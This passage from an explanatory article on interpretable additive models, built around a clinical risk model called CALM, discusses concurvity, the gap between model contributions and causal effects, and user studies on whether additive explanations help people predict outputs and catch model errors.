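All three models fit the training data equally well. Their predictions differ only for a patient whose cancer is mentioned in just one section, and the data contain no such patient. In the third run, the explanation shows the second mention of cancer lowering the risk.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity, and it also occurs when the repetition is only approximate. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports that in housing data where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, the data determine the sum of the two terms well but not the individual terms. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training algorithms can produce contradictory additive models with equal accuracy.

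The 50 questions used for CALM overlap a good deal. Two are about oxygen saturation, and at least six are about some form of heart disease. If the effect of heart disease is spread over six answers, each will rank lower than a single combined answer would. Age has no close duplicate, which may partly explain why it ranks so high. Vomiting blood may score low because a separate question about gastrointestinal bleeding carries some of the risk.

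Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose training with a penalty on the correlations between terms:

$$R = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\text{Corr}(f_i, f_j)\bigr|$$

They tested it on data with two features, only the first of which determined the outcome, and trained 40 neural additive models from different starting points for each setting. When the features were identical, models trained without the penalty used both. With the penalty, each model used only one, chosen arbitrarily. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalty made the models more likely to use the feature that determined the outcome. A moderate penalty removed the correlation between the features' contributions without reducing accuracy.

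A tidier explanation may not be truer. Zhang and colleagues tested neural additive models on two sets of three features. One set contained all the direct influences on the outcome, and the other replaced one of these with a variable further back in the causal chain. The average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference close to the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. For CALM, this would mean retraining it a few times and reporting the range of each contribution. A developer could also add up the contributions of overlapping questions about heart disease and report a single total, which is much more stable than its parts.

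Madsen and colleagues raise the same issue about post-hoc explanations, which can contradict each other for two equally accurate models. They argue that models with built-in explanations avoid this arbitrariness because every training run uses the same concepts and the same form of sum. CALM's runs also share a fixed list of components, which makes their explanations easy to compare, but the explanations from the three runs above still disagree. Each run's contributions are faithful to that run's model, but they are not evidence of how much the medical history matters in general.

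### What the model uses and what causes the outcome

Even a contribution that is the same in every training run describes the model, not the patient's body, as K and colleagues warn in their paper's limitations. A protective medication could have a positive contribution to the predicted risk of death because doctors prescribe it for severe conditions.

An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how:

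| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild illness | 100 | 3 (3%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 180 | 27 (15%) | 820 | 40 (5%) |

If the drug causes the difference within each row, it reduces deaths by a quarter in both groups. But 15% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 5% of the others, because most severely ill patients receive it. A model that uses only the medication list gives the drug a contribution of about +1.2 to the log-odds of death, relative to no drug. That number is correct for predicting who will die, and it is faithful to the model because deleting the drug from the note would lower the predicted log-odds by exactly that amount. Withholding the drug from the patient would still raise the real risk of death.

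If another component recorded how ill each patient was, the drug's term could become negative. Adding the right information can bring a contribution closer to a causal effect, but the explanation doesn't show whether any relevant information is missing. Lengerich and colleagues mention a well-known case in which an additive model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that patients with asthma received more intensive care. The additive form let researchers notice the pattern, but they needed medical knowledge to recognize that asthma was not protective.

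### Whether additive explanations help people

A faithful explanation might still be of little use to its reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest controlled study of this question, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, the simplest additive model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its rounded predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

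In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its output more accurately than the other groups did. But when the model had eight features, the participants who saw its coefficients guessed least accurately.

Seeing the coefficients did not improve people's price estimates. Participants with any version of the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than those without one, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions. People who saw the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature one.

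Transparency also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the difference. Participants who could see the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where they gave their own estimate before seeing the model.

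In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked 173 people to work with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants guessed how the classifier would label each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. Explanations appeared as highlighted words while participants edited the 20 practice reviews, but not during the 10 test reviews. One classifier was logistic regression on single words, which is strictly additive, and the other was BERT.

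| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Drop in confidence, practice | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its coefficients | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, coefficients of a linear imitation | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
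| BERT, the same with a list of key words | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for the additive classifier. Seeing its coefficients helped people a great deal with editing, but most of the benefit disappeared once they could no longer see them. Arora and colleagues call the remaining gain of 3 points statistically significant, although the 95% confidence interval in their table includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0).

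The most effective explanation of BERT came from a linear classifier trained to imitate it. The classifier agreed with BERT on 88% of new reviews, so its coefficients did not exactly describe BERT's calculation. But each word had the same coefficient in every review, and participants could learn a list of 40 words and use it later. This shows that an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful. It also supports one argument for additive models, that people can learn fixed contributions more easily than contributions that change with every document.

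In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result on finding errors. They trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high wind. After practising on 16 cases with feedback, 42 participants predicted new cases with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. Participants correctly answered 48% of questions about how the model worked and 33% of questions about where it was wrong, compared with 20% and 17% expected from guessing. A chatbot that explained the model made no difference compared with written guidance.

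However, every participant saw the model's curves, so the study can't show that the curves caused the improvement. People already know that few cyclists like strong wind, and the feedback also showed participants when the model was wrong.

Pair terms seem to be especially hard to read. In the study of conditional feature effects, 25 people answered questions about how bicycle rentals change with the hour. They were right 54% of the time with separate curves for working days and days off, and 34% of the time with a main curve and heat maps of feature pairs. Even the 13 participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning scored 31% with the heat maps. The researchers did not vary the order of the two conditions, so practice may account for some of the gap. K and colleagues propose the same kind of heat map for CALM².

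These studies mostly tested laypeople on small tables or short reviews, and doctors reading a patient's contributions may behave differently. But CALM's 50 answers are far more than the eight features that overwhelmed people in the apartment experiments. A direct test would give doctors the same cases with no model, with the estimated risk alone, or with the risk and its contributions. It should include some cases with a planted mistake, such as a wrongly extracted oxygen level, to measure whether the contributions help doctors notice the mistake or make them more likely to accept it.
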